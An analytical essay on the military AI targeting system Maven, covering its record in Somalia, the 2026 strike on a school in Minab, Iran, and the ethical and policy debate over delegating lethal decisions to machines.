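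Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the greater number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19 or so. The change in the last row, from one in seven strikes (about 9 of 64) to a little over one in five (about 32 of 153), is less certain. With numbers that small, a difference of this size could easily arise by chance.

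Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. US forces there no longer needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and lower-ranking commanders could approve strikes. These changes alone could have produced both more strikes and more deaths per strike. Kraus's account of the operators disconnecting Maven is another reason for caution, because it means they weren't using it for part of the "after" period.

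Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This conclusion is fair, and narrower than the headline suggests. Comparing deaths before and after the military introduced the software can show that they did not fall, but not how many people would have died without it. The figures therefore do not establish that Maven caused any deaths or that it saved no one.

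A better test would compare strikes made with and without Maven under the same rules, in similar places and against similar targets. But the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used Maven, as the Airwars version of *Maven's dawn* notes (Shabibi, 2026), and it may not always know. In February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and an official said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify them. When Airwars investigated a civilian's death in those strikes, the military said it had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI. Without records of which strikes used Maven, nobody can learn from them whether the software makes mistakes more or less likely.

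### More precise attacks, and more of them

People made terrible mistakes long before they had Maven. *"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) begins with the 2015 US bombing of a hospital in Afghanistan, which killed 42 staff and patients. It also cites the August 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, including an aid worker. Kraus reports that a member of the Maven team blamed the Kabul deaths on resistance at Google, an early contractor that left the project, because that resistance had delayed applying AI to drone video.

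He may be partly right. The Air Force's inspector general found that the people watching the drone's video had missed a child who was visible at the site two minutes before the launch. Software that detected the child might have stopped the strike. But the watchers had also followed the aid worker's car for hours and mistaken his ordinary errands for preparations to attack. They could already see the car, so software that put a box around it wouldn't have corrected that mistake.

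A Google engineer who opposed the contract complained that people who say AI will save lives rarely say how. The Kabul case suggests that the software could do so by looking for civilians as well as targets. It could watch the area until the crew can no longer call off the strike, or alert an analyst when a building on the target list starts to look like a school. Both uses would give people a reason to stop and look again, so they largely avoid the objection, reported alongside such hopes in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, that technology is no substitute for professional judgment. A false alarm would result in a delay or a missed target.

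More precise strikes can still kill more people in total:

civilian deaths = number of attacks × civilian deaths per attack.

Suppose a force carries out 100 attacks that kill an average of 0.4 civilians each, or 40 in all. If software halves the deaths per attack but lets the force carry out 300 attacks, 60 civilians die. The supplier could correctly say that the attacks had become more precise while a monitor correctly reported more civilian deaths.

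Whether the software did harm then depends on what the force would have done about the other 200 targets without it. If the force would have left them alone, the software led to 20 more deaths. If it would have shelled the same places, killing an average of 0.5 civilians at each, 140 civilians would have died without the software, and the software saved 80 people. Advocates tend to assume that the attacks would have happened anyway, while critics tend to assume that they would not have. With Maven's help, the 18th Airborne Corps once passed 267 possible targets in a day to the Ukrainians, who were already firing at an invading army with whatever they had. In Somalia, the United States could more easily have chosen not to strike.

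Commanders can use the time that software saves to prepare more targets or to check each one more carefully. If software cuts the time a team needs to prepare a target from an hour to ten minutes, the team can prepare six targets in an hour, or prepare one and spend the other 50 minutes watching who comes and goes. The ICRC points out that slowing down, which soldiers call tactical patience, is a recognized way to reduce civilian casualties. Commanders who want to use the time for checking need people to do it, but according to The Intercept (2026), the Pentagon has slashed the staff of its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence while making more use of AI, including Maven, both to find targets and to limit civilian harm.

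## The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the south of the country. It was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* reports that staff phoned parents to collect their children after bombs began falling on Tehran. Some children were still waiting when the missiles hit. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base, in a building that had once belonged to the base.

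A UN fact-finding mission put the death toll at 157, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Airwars had already reached the same figures by identifying victims by name, so the mission may have drawn on its work. Airwars thinks the total could be as high as 168, and Iranian authorities have given higher figures. The count of named victims is the safest minimum, because Iran kept most foreign journalists out and used the deaths for propaganda.

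*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds, with help from the Maven Smart System, and 13,000 within a month. The first day's rate does not show how long anyone spent checking the Minab site, because staffs prepare many targets years before a war. But *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's September investigation found staff had far less time to finalize targets than in past conflicts. Erfan writes a partisan newsletter, and his headline goes further than the findings he relays, which list AI as one of three failures.

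### A military label on a school

Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from March 2026, reports that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the building and the base, the watchtowers came down, and three public entrances opened. The school had a painted sports field, blue and pink walls, and an online presence. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still listed the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, used the agency's data to set the strike's coordinates.

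An analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019 in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a *Los Angeles Times* report. A US official gave AP a similar account. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. The US military therefore had the correct information for about seven years without getting it to the people who chose the targets, whereas the crew of the *Vincennes* had the correct information aboard their own ship.

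*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, CNN) reports that senior officers also bypassed more general warnings that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of Cohen's sources said the officers did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The platform that staff used to develop targets displayed these alerts, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Anyone who read such an alert would not have learned that the building was a school, but would have realised that they did not know its current use.

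Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had cut Central Command's team of specialists in preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and that no such specialist looked at the Minab site before the strike. A Central Command spokesman denied that only one person had the job but gave no other number, according to the Daily Herald. Wes Bryant, who had worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told AP that the cuts also stopped work on updating the "no-strike list" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. He said the list was already well known to be out of date when he worked there. A full team might have caught the mistake, but even before the cuts, staff had not fixed the list that should have prevented it.

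### Expecting Maven to notice

Maven did not flag old or inconsistent intelligence in the Minab file, though some people at Central Command had expected it to, according to Bloomberg's sources. Palantir, which built Maven, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

Lee and See's three grounds for trusting a system were its record, how it works and what its designers meant it to do. Officers may have had good grounds of all three kinds for trusting Maven to gather information in one place and match weapons to targets. Nobody has published evidence of any grounds for trusting it to detect that a file was seven years old. The staff may have assumed that a system with access to so many sources also compared them. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone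 had tested whether it did.

A lack of warnings is reassuring only if the software checks for the problem. Suppose 20 of 1,000 target files are dangerously out of date. A program that catches 90 percent of such files, with no false alarms, would leave two bad files among the 982 it did not flag, or about 0.2 percent. A program that never checks the age of a file would leave all 20 among 1,000 unflagged files, or 2 percent. An officer who mistook the second program for the first would underestimate the danger about tenfold. An unflagged file would look the same with either program, so the only clue would be that the second program never flagged a file for being out of date.

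Palantir's reply is reasonable about the data, because the military owns the database and a supplier can't be expected to know which buildings in Minab have become schools. But the company sold a product that cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes, partly by reducing the time spent on checking. Its customers needed to know which checks the software left out, and no public evidence shows whether Palantir told them or whether they asked.

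After the strike, Palantir added functions to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people had missed. Erfan takes this as a sign that the company was fixing the gap that contributed to the strike. That is probably right, but it also supports Palantir's account of what Maven was for, because it suggests that Maven lacked these functions when the staff mistakenly relied on it to check the intelligence.

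Bloomberg's and CNN's accounts are hard to reconcile. If the target-development platform already displayed warnings about old intelligence, it is odd that staff were waiting for Maven to provide one. Perhaps the people finalizing the list used a different system from the one with the warnings, or senior officers had dismissed the warnings before those people received the list. The two explanations would put the blame on different people.

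### Software, records or haste

People can make this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999, the US bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly relying on an outdated map (Just Security). In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof cites research that attributed half of the incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan to misidentification. She blames the Pentagon's targeting process, whether or not AI was part of it.

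In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that sources including former military officials told him in March that the compound was probably on a target list people had compiled over decades. They said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, rather than fixed ones it had already identified. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since an internet search could have turned up the school.

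Sources involved in the Pentagon's internal review later told Bloomberg that AI had played a larger part. According to EconoTimes, they said that Maven had included the site among its recommended targets for the first day, and that some staff had placed too much confidence in its recommendations. This is compatible with most of what Albergotti reported, since people could have created the bad record and Maven could then have used it to recommend the site. Just Security warns that software used in this way can give an old mistake "a false aura of analytical confidence". An officer who saw the site on Maven's list might have taken that as a second opinion, even though it only repeated the DIA's old entry.

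One strike cannot establish Defense One's (2026) conclusion that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate it, because a similar error happened in 1999 at a much slower pace. Showing that Maven's speed was to blame would require knowing how many targets Central Command would have attacked without Maven, and whether Minab would have been among them. The naval base there is about 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz, so it might well have been on even a much shorter list. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) makes the more defensible claim that AI can amplify an organization's existing failures.

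Commanders decided to move so fast. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of the strikes with military victory. Commanders could make a good argument for attacking missile launchers and enemy leaders by surprise on the first day of a war, because launchers move, leaders go into hiding, and delay could lead to American deaths. But that argument is a poor reason to rush an attack on a building that had been in the same place for more than a decade.

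If CNN's sources are right, the decision to go ahead despite the warnings is the most important of these explanations. Any large set of records contains errors, so whoever orders 1,000 attacks also decides how thoroughly to check for those errors. The case against the commanders could be weaker if nearly every file on Iran carried the same warning, because the warning would not have helped them decide which files to check first. Some of the blame would then fall on whoever designed the warning. CNN's sources spoke of repeated warnings but did not say how many files had them.

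### More time, or the missing note

Checking the list again would have been slow but possible. If each of the 1,000 targets took an hour, 50 analysts working 12-hour days could have finished in less than two days. They could have started with the fixed sites with the oldest files and left each one off the list until someone had looked at a recent picture of it.

Under the rule for when to check again, even a small chance of error could justify a delay. Suppose there was a 2 percent chance that the file was wrong and an 80 percent chance that a new image would reveal the error. Even if a wrongful strike counted as only 19 times as bad as a missed target, which is far too low for a school full of children, the check would prevent an expected harm of 0.02 × 0.8 × 19, or about 0.3 times the harm of a missed target. Waiting would therefore be worthwhile unless it gave the target about a 30 percent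 chance or more of escaping. Boats and crews might leave a naval base during a two-day delay, but the building would still be there to strike afterward.

More time would have helped only if someone had used it to look at new information. Staff had reviewed the building several times over the years without correcting the record, so more hours with the same file would probably have produced the same answer. Ten minutes with a current satellite image might have been enough to find the error.

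Connecting the 2019 note to the main database would have been more reliable than slowing down. Military experts told Albergotti that a site identified as a school would have come off the target list. That would have spared the building however fast the attack moved, if someone had acted on the note. But the base next door would still have been a lawful target, and AP's analysis of satellite images found that the strikes hit at least five buildings in the compound. A commander who knew about the school would have had to consider a smaller weapon, or an attack at night when the classrooms were empty.

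The note could protect only the one school that an analyst happened to notice. Linking the databases would not protect clinics or schools that no analyst had recorded. To find those, someone would have to compare old entries with new images across the whole list, tedious work that software may do well.

### What the inquiry has not settled

The Pentagon gave its investigation to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted a first version of the report in April, according to members of Congress. In May, Central Command's chief, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026)). Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the midterm elections on November 3. As of October 23, the Pentagon had not published the report or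 announced a date.

Until the report appears, most of what is known about the causes comes from officials who spoke anonymously. Several basic questions remain open.

| Question | What public accounts say |
|---|---|
| How did the site get onto the first day's list? | Bloomberg's sources say Maven recommended it; Albergotti's say it was probably on a list people had built up over decades |
| Did anyone vet the intelligence? | US doctrine includes an optional vetting step, but it is unclear whether anyone used it |
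| Who bypassed the warnings? | CNN's sources say senior commanders, but CNN does not name them |
| How many missiles hit the school? | The UN mission says two, Just Security said three, and AP could not verify a number |
| Did anyone look again between missiles? | Unknown |

The last question matters because, according to Just Security, the principal moved pupils into a prayer room after the first missile struck, and the second hit that room. Someone may have had a last chance to use a new image of the site and stop the strike, but only if some of the missiles were not yet in flight.

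The delay also makes another mistake more likely. Cohen's sources told him that Central Command had "locked down" what investigators learned from interviews, so only a handful of officers could see it while others were still launching strikes. By early July, Central Command had also not ordered the detailed review that DIA analysts almost always do after a notable strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace it. But a commander choosing targets in June needed to know how the error had happened, whatever the investigators later decided about blame.

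President Trump said in the summer that he had seen nothing to make him believe the United States had carried out the attack. Cooper later testified that the attack "correlated" with a US strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays another Bloomberg report.

### Who answers for the decision

David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision. Bloomberg also describes Maven as informing a decision that people made. Petraeus is very likely right, which matters for responsibility because a person can then be asked to explain the attack. But the person's approval did nothing to protect the school, since someone who sees only a file describing a naval building has no reason to reject the target.

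According to EconoTimes, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime because its target was a civilian object. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026), the lawyer Gabor Rona explains that the mission called the strike an indiscriminate attack resulting from a reckless failure to verify the target. He thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

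Proving recklessness may not be enough to prove a war crime. Six months before the mission reported, Just Security argued that prosecutors under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, would have to prove intent and knowledge, and that even gross negligence would not be enough. On that view, officers who sincerely believed they were attacking a naval building did not intentionally attack a school. But the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient in a 2003 judgment on attacks against civilians in Sarajevo.

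CNN's report about the warnings came after Just Security's analysis and strengthens the argument for recklessness. It doesn't prove knowledge, because a commander who is warned that a file is old may still not know that the building is a school. Just Security considered dereliction of duty under US military law a more realistic charge, since prosecutors would only need to show that someone had a duty to verify the target, knew or should have known of that duty, and neglected it.

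A strike can also be unlawful without being a crime. Just Security doubts that relying on years-old data about a fixed site could satisfy the duty to verify targets when ordinary satellite images showed a school. The United States holds that a reasonable mistake made in good faith is lawful, so under that view the strike's legality would depend largely on whether relying on the data was reasonable. It would be a weak defense for an officer to say that Maven did not flag the problem if the officer had never checked whether Maven could do so.

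### The second check

Central Command responded partly by using more AI. Together with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir, it made dozens of changes to the Maven system, according to The Yeshiva World. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building's use is military or civilian. The command also uses more publicly available information and has strengthened its procedures for updating information on old targets before a strike. Officials stress that people still decide whether to attack.

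It makes sense to use AI to catch this kind of error. There was plenty of public evidence that the site was a school, and a program can compare thousands of old entries with new images and online maps far faster than a depleted staff can. A false alarm usually takes up some of an analyst's time. An enemy could exploit the check by listing a barracks as a school on a public map, so a flag should lead to a closer look rather than automatic removal from the list.

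How much the check adds depends on its sources. Suppose 20 of 1,000 files are wrong and human reviewers catch ten of them. A second check that catches half of the remaining errors would leave five. But if it uses the same records the reviewers relied on when they missed those errors, it might catch one or none. Maven's new check is independent of the old DIA entry when it uses a recent image or a public listing. It adds almost nothing when it looks for inconsistencies among documents that all derive from that entry, because they can all repeat the same mistake.

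It is less independent in other ways, because the same company builds both the software that recommends targets and the software that checks them, and the same command uses both under the same pressure to produce targets. If both functions use the same faulty component to match coordinates to buildings, it could attach a school's photograph to the wrong building in each. Nobody outside the program has published enough about the design to say whether they share such components.

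People may also check less once the software is checking too. In the same example, if reviewers came to rely on Maven and caught only four of the 20 errors, and the software caught half of the other 16, eight would still get through, only slightly fewer than the ten that got through when people worked alone. Central Command would lose most of the benefit if it treated the new function as a reason to keep its civilian-harm team small.

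The new check also leaves part of the original problem unsolved. According to The Yeshiva World, Maven can't correct the military's authoritative databases. If Maven flags a building as a likely school and an analyst removes it from that day's list, the old label will stay in the database until someone changes it by hand. The next planner could again see the building labeled as a naval facility, with the correction stored in another system, as it was in 2019.

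## Whether a more accurate machine should be allowed to decide

People approved the mistaken strike on the Minab school. If a machine would make fewer such mistakes, keeping people in charge may seem hard to defend. Suppose an armed force has a system that finds and attacks enemy vehicles on its own. Long and realistic trials show that it would wrongly attack 5 of every 1,000 civilian vehicles it examined, while human crews would wrongly attack 10. Must a commander let it decide which vehicles to attack?

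Navies already delegate the decision to fire to a machine in one narrow setting. The Phalanx gun on many warships can fire at an incoming missile without waiting for an operator's approval. The United States wants far more uncrewed weapons, though not all of them will choose their own targets. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon plans to put its scattered drone programs under one headquarters, which should start operating by October 2027.

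### The argument for delegation

The argument runs as follows:

1. If two ways of fighting achieve the same military purpose, a commander should choose the one that wrongly kills fewer people.
2. Letting the system decide wrongly kills fewer people.
3. No other duty outweighs saving those lives.
4. So the commander should let the system decide.

Fewer wrongful deaths are surely better. The law already requires attackers to take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and anyone who prefers human crews to a more accurate machine has to explain to some families why that preference was worth their relatives' lives.

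In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), the American roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known case that machines could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. He argued that a robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure, and that it feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge. It also need not share the human habit of ignoring evidence that contradicts expectations, which Arkin partly blames for the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655. He cites a US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq in 2006, in which about 10 percent admitted mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. Only 47 percent of the soldiers and 38 percent of the marines agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect.

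The survey shows that war makes some soldiers cruel, but it doesn't show how often they shoot the wrong person, or that a machine would do so less often. Stress doesn't explain every mistake either. The staff who prepared the Minab strike were not under fire, and the people who watched the aid worker's car in Kabul had hours to do it. A machine that felt no fear would have been just as likely to attack the school if it had relied on the same record. Arkin's argument is much stronger for a soldier at a checkpoint who has two seconds to decide whether an approaching car carries a bomb. A robot could let the car come closer, because the army would lose only a robot if the car exploded.

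The thought experiment assumes that the system is more accurate. A more accurate system may still not reduce deaths if the force then attacks more often. The thought experiment also compares the system only with crews working alone, leaving out a third option in which the system proposes each attack and a person can stop it.

If the person's mistakes were unrelated to the system's, both would wrongly approve attacks on only about one civilian vehicle in 20,000. In practice, their mistakes would overlap, since dust and darkness impair both eyesight and cameras. But if the person caught even half of the system's errors, attacks on civilian vehicles would fall from 5 in 1,000 to 2.5. Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding a person to a more accurate AI tended to make the results worse, but the people in those experiments could overrule the AI in either direction. A person who can only stop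 attacks can't add a wrongful one, although they can let a real enemy escape.

The argument therefore supports full delegation only where a human check would do more harm than good. That is plainly the case when a missile is ten seconds from a ship. It could be the case when a drone has lost its radio link, or when tired officers at a headquarters stop only one bad attack in ten. It is much less likely when the target is a truck that has been parked beside a house since morning.

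### Who answers for a mistake

Some philosophers think that letting a machine decide is wrong even when it saves lives, because nobody is responsible for the deaths that still occur. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control and foresee it. A machine that learns may act in ways that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted.

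Robert Sparrow applied this to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007) by asking who could be blamed for an atrocity. The programmers may have warned the army about the system's limits. The commander ordered the mission but did not choose the victims. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow believes a war is just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

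The usual reply is that commanders are accountable for deploying the system. DeWees and colleagues want commanders to write down the trade-offs the software will apply, including, for example, that they accept a 12 percent chance that a pilot won't survive. They argue that if each trade-off can be traced to a named person, that person is responsible for the results.

The reply is better than it first looks, because a commander can foresee a rate of error without foreseeing any particular error. Suppose tests show that 0.5 percent of the system's attacks hit civilians, and she authorizes 200 attacks. The chance that at least one will hit civilians is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, so she can't say afterwards that nobody could have expected civilians to be hit. If she sends the system somewhere very different from where its developers tested it, she no longer knows the rate, and she is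 to blame for taking that risk.

A careful commander might still use a well-tested system that fails in a way no test revealed, and then perhaps nobody deserves blame. The same is true when a shell falls short because of a flaw no inspector could have found, and armies still fire shells. Sparrow could answer, correctly, that a shell does not choose its target, but he would still have to show why having someone to blame matters more than the lives the system saves.

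Responsibility also includes duties that do not depend on blame. An officer who did nothing wrong can still have a duty to explain a death, see that the family receives compensation and prevent similar deaths, and a service can assign that duty before the first attack. Human approval of an attack does not guarantee that any of these things will happen, as the long wait for a public account of the Minab strike shows.

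Criminal law is harder to adapt. International courts can convict commanders for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. But a machine cannot commit a crime, so a prosecutor would have to prove the commander's own guilt, which would be impossible for some deaths. A state that delegates these decisions to machines could reduce the problem by making it an offense to release a weapon outside its tested limits.

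### The dignity of the person killed

In 2013, Christof Heyns, the UN's expert on unlawful killings, told the Human Rights Council that machines "lack morality and mortality" and should not have power over life and death. On this view, whoever kills a person owes them at least the recognition that they are a human being. A program that matches a shape to a pattern does not recognize anyone as human, and making it more accurate would not change that.

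But a missile or an order can be just as impersonal. An artillery crew firing at a map reference 20 kilometers away knows nothing about the people there. Soldiers who can see their enemies sometimes kill them out of hatred, which doesn't respect their dignity either. A person also chooses to release the machine, and knows about as much about whom it will kill as the person who chose the map reference, though a defender of Heyns might point to that earlier choice as a difference. Anyone who accepts the dignity argument should therefore also object to much ordinary bombardment and to the rapid approvals that one officer described giving Maven.

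The people in danger may not want a human to decide either. If a villager learned that human crews would mistakenly kill ten of her neighbors and the machine would kill five, she would have a strong reason to choose the machine.

The dignity argument does cover something that a count of wrongful killings leaves out. While fighting in the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell chose not to shoot a half-dressed enemy soldier who was running along a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. The philosopher Michael Walzer discusses the episode in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Shooting the man would have been lawful, so a machine that followed the law perfectly would have been allowed to kill him.

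Suppose human crews in one campaign would wrongly kill ten civilians but spare 15 enemy soldiers they could lawfully have shot. A machine would wrongly kill only five civilians, but it would also kill those 15 soldiers. Some commanders would count the soldiers' deaths as a further advantage, because the soldiers might have fought again the next day. Others would think an army that never shows mercy loses something valuable, even if it breaks no rule. No one knows how often soldiers hold back in this way, so no one can say how large that loss would be.

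### Officers who stop judging

Delegation may also harm the people who no longer decide. The philosopher Shannon Vallor argued in *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013) that moral judgment is a skill people acquire through practice, and that autonomous weapons could deprive soldiers of that practice. This would eventually make delegation more dangerous, because someone still has to know when to switch the system off. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in factories and power plants, where automation leaves operators with the hardest cases but takes away the routine work that would have prepared them.

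Some evidence from medicine suggests that doctors can lose skill when they get used to working with AI. In 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues reported on Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the colon. Before the clinics had AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of examinations. After it was introduced, they found one in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without it. Changes in patients or workload may have contributed to the drop, and spotting a growth is not a moral judgment. Still, the doctors were experienced, and the drop appeared within months.

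The best reply is that officers can practice separately, as airline pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators. Simulators are less convincing as practice for moral decisions, because nobody dies in them and someone has usually designed the scenario with an answer in mind. Letting officers keep making a tenth of the actual decisions would be more realistic. But in the thought experiment, that would raise the number of civilian vehicles attacked from 10 to 11 in every 2,000, and no one could decently tell a family that their relative had died so that officers could stay in practice.

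A third way avoids that drawback. Officers could record what they would have done in a sample of real cases while the system's decisions took effect, and then learn how the cases turned out. They would not feel the weight of real responsibility, but they would be judging real people on real evidence. Loss of skill is therefore the easiest of the three objections to meet, provided a service pays for the practice. The US Senate may want to know more about that loss first. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a draft defense bill would have the Pentagon assess how using AI affects essential warfighting skills.

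### Evacuation and promotion

The argument for delegation is somewhat stronger when the machine chooses whom to evacuate rather than whom to kill. A medic with 20 casualties may have no time to think and no surgeon to call. The worry about dignity is weaker, because nobody intends the death of the person who has to wait, and a medic can stay with him. The loss of skill is a greater worry, because medics will have to sort the wounded by eye whenever a battery dies or the enemy jams the network.

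A machine can be more accurate than a person only about each casualty's chance of survival. The service could delegate those estimates, but it would still have to set the priorities itself.

The argument for delegating decisions to a machine is weakest for promotion, even though promotion involves no deaths. No one can show that a machine makes half as many bad promotions as a board, because no one learns how the rejected officers would have done. Boards have time to read the files, so a machine's speed matters little. An officer can also reasonably expect reasons from people who have considered the whole record. How much of a decision a machine should make therefore depends on whether anyone can measure the machine's advantage and whether people have time to decide, as well as on how serious the decision is.

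### A machine that can only hold fire

A machine could also be allowed to stop attacks but not to start them. Arkin's robots include a similar check, an "ethical governor" that blocks any attack the rules forbid. The Australian researchers Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott have proposed a similar safeguard, called minimally just AI, for ordinary weapons. A missile with this software would turn away if it recognized a person surrendering or a protected symbol, such as a red cross.

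Letting an AI system veto an attack usually requires much less trust than following its recommendation to kill. Suppose a staff proposes 1,000 attacks, 20 of them on civilians by mistake, and a mediocre system blocks 10 of the mistaken attacks and 98 of the 980 valid ones.

| | Attacks blocked | Value of each block | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken attacks | 10 | +19 | +190 |
| Valid attacks | 98 | −1 | −98 |

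As in the earlier example of the threshold rule, wrongly attacking someone is taken to be 19 times as bad as missing a real target. The commander therefore does better to obey every block, even though only about 9 percent of them are right. If the same system had recommended 108 attacks and been right on ten of them, no decent commander would have followed it. With a calibrated probability, the two uses would be equivalent, since being 95 percent sure of a target is the same as having 5 percent doubt. They differ in what happens when the system is wrong, because obeying a wrong block means missing a real target, while following a wrong recommendation means attacking somewho is not a target.

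A veto can still get people killed if it wrongly blocks air support for soldiers under fire. If each wrongly blocked attack in the example were twice as harmful, the veto would do slightly more harm than good. A system that could stop a ship from shooting down incoming missiles would need to be almost as reliable as the ship's gun.

The enemy can also exploit a veto by painting red crosses on ammunition trucks, which is a war crime. A sensible design would let a commander override the veto after another officer had looked at the target, and record the reason. Staff would also have to avoid treating the lack of a veto as confirmation that a target was valid. Some officers seem to have made that mistake with Maven at Minab.

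The objections are much weaker when the machine can only veto attacks. The dignity argument hardly applies, because the machine kills nobody. Officers keep their skills, because they still have to judge every attack. Someone must answer for soldiers who die because the machine blocked an attack, but the commander who chose to install the veto can do that.

### How rules express the limit

Governments have mostly based their limits on human involvement, without setting an error rate below which a machine may decide. Their wording differs, and The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website, compares several versions.

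| Source | Wording |
|---|---|
| United States, Directive 3000.09 | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" |
| United Kingdom, policy of November 2024 | "appropriate human oversight" |
| NATO, principles revised in July 2024 | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" |
| 42 states at UN talks, September 2025 | "meaningful human control" |

The US phrase allows the most delegation. The directive, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires realistic testing, training and established procedures so that the department can have "sufficient confidence" in a weapon. Senior officials must also review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. But the directive does not require a person to approve each target. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an official said that under the directive a human operator "has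 always been in the loop". That is true only if "in the loop" includes switching on a weapon that then picks its own targets. The official added that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, which is the usual reply to Matthias and Sparrow.

On June 5, 2026, soon after the Pentagon's quarrel with the AI company Anthropic over uses that included fully autonomous weapons, the president ordered an update of the directive by early September and a review every year after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive dates from 2012 and had never had a fixed schedule for revision. The White House memorandum requires AI for national security to be "controllable", which it defines as able to be monitored and corrected as needed. A commander could meet that standard without approving any individual attack.

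Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary a week later to warn that a hasty rewrite could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He said the existing procedures help ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within a set area, resist enemy interference and stop on command. He also asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire caused by targeting recommendations from decision-support systems, which the 2023 directive does not cover. CSIS goes further and proposes treating the whole chain of software, from sensor to shot, as a weapon system. That would close the gap that Rosen and Anderson-Samways identified, but without a careful definition it would also send many harmless map tools for review.

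Congress has tried to define "appropriate." Liang notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. A draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would require that people be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. It would also require the system to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. A related U.S. Senate bill (2026) would sort systems by how much human judgment they need to limit the risk to troops and civilians. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon.

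The Senate draft also bans AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, however accurate the AI is. This ban is easy to defend because nobody can collect a track record of nuclear launches, and one mistake could kill millions.

Outside the United States, the broadest agreement is the 2023 political declaration on military AI. Under it, states should keep military AI within a responsible chain of command, have senior officials oversee the most dangerous uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is voluntary and does not bar countries that endorse it from letting a machine choose whom to kill.

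Supporters of a treaty usually want "meaningful human control", a phrase the British campaign group Article 36 introduced into the debate in 2013. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it more exactly in 2018, with two conditions. First, a system must respond to the moral reasons that the people behind it would recognize and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Second, its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and their responsibility for it. On this definition, an officer who approves a strike every 20 seconds may not have meaningful control, while a commander who releases a well-understood weapon over an empty sea may have it.

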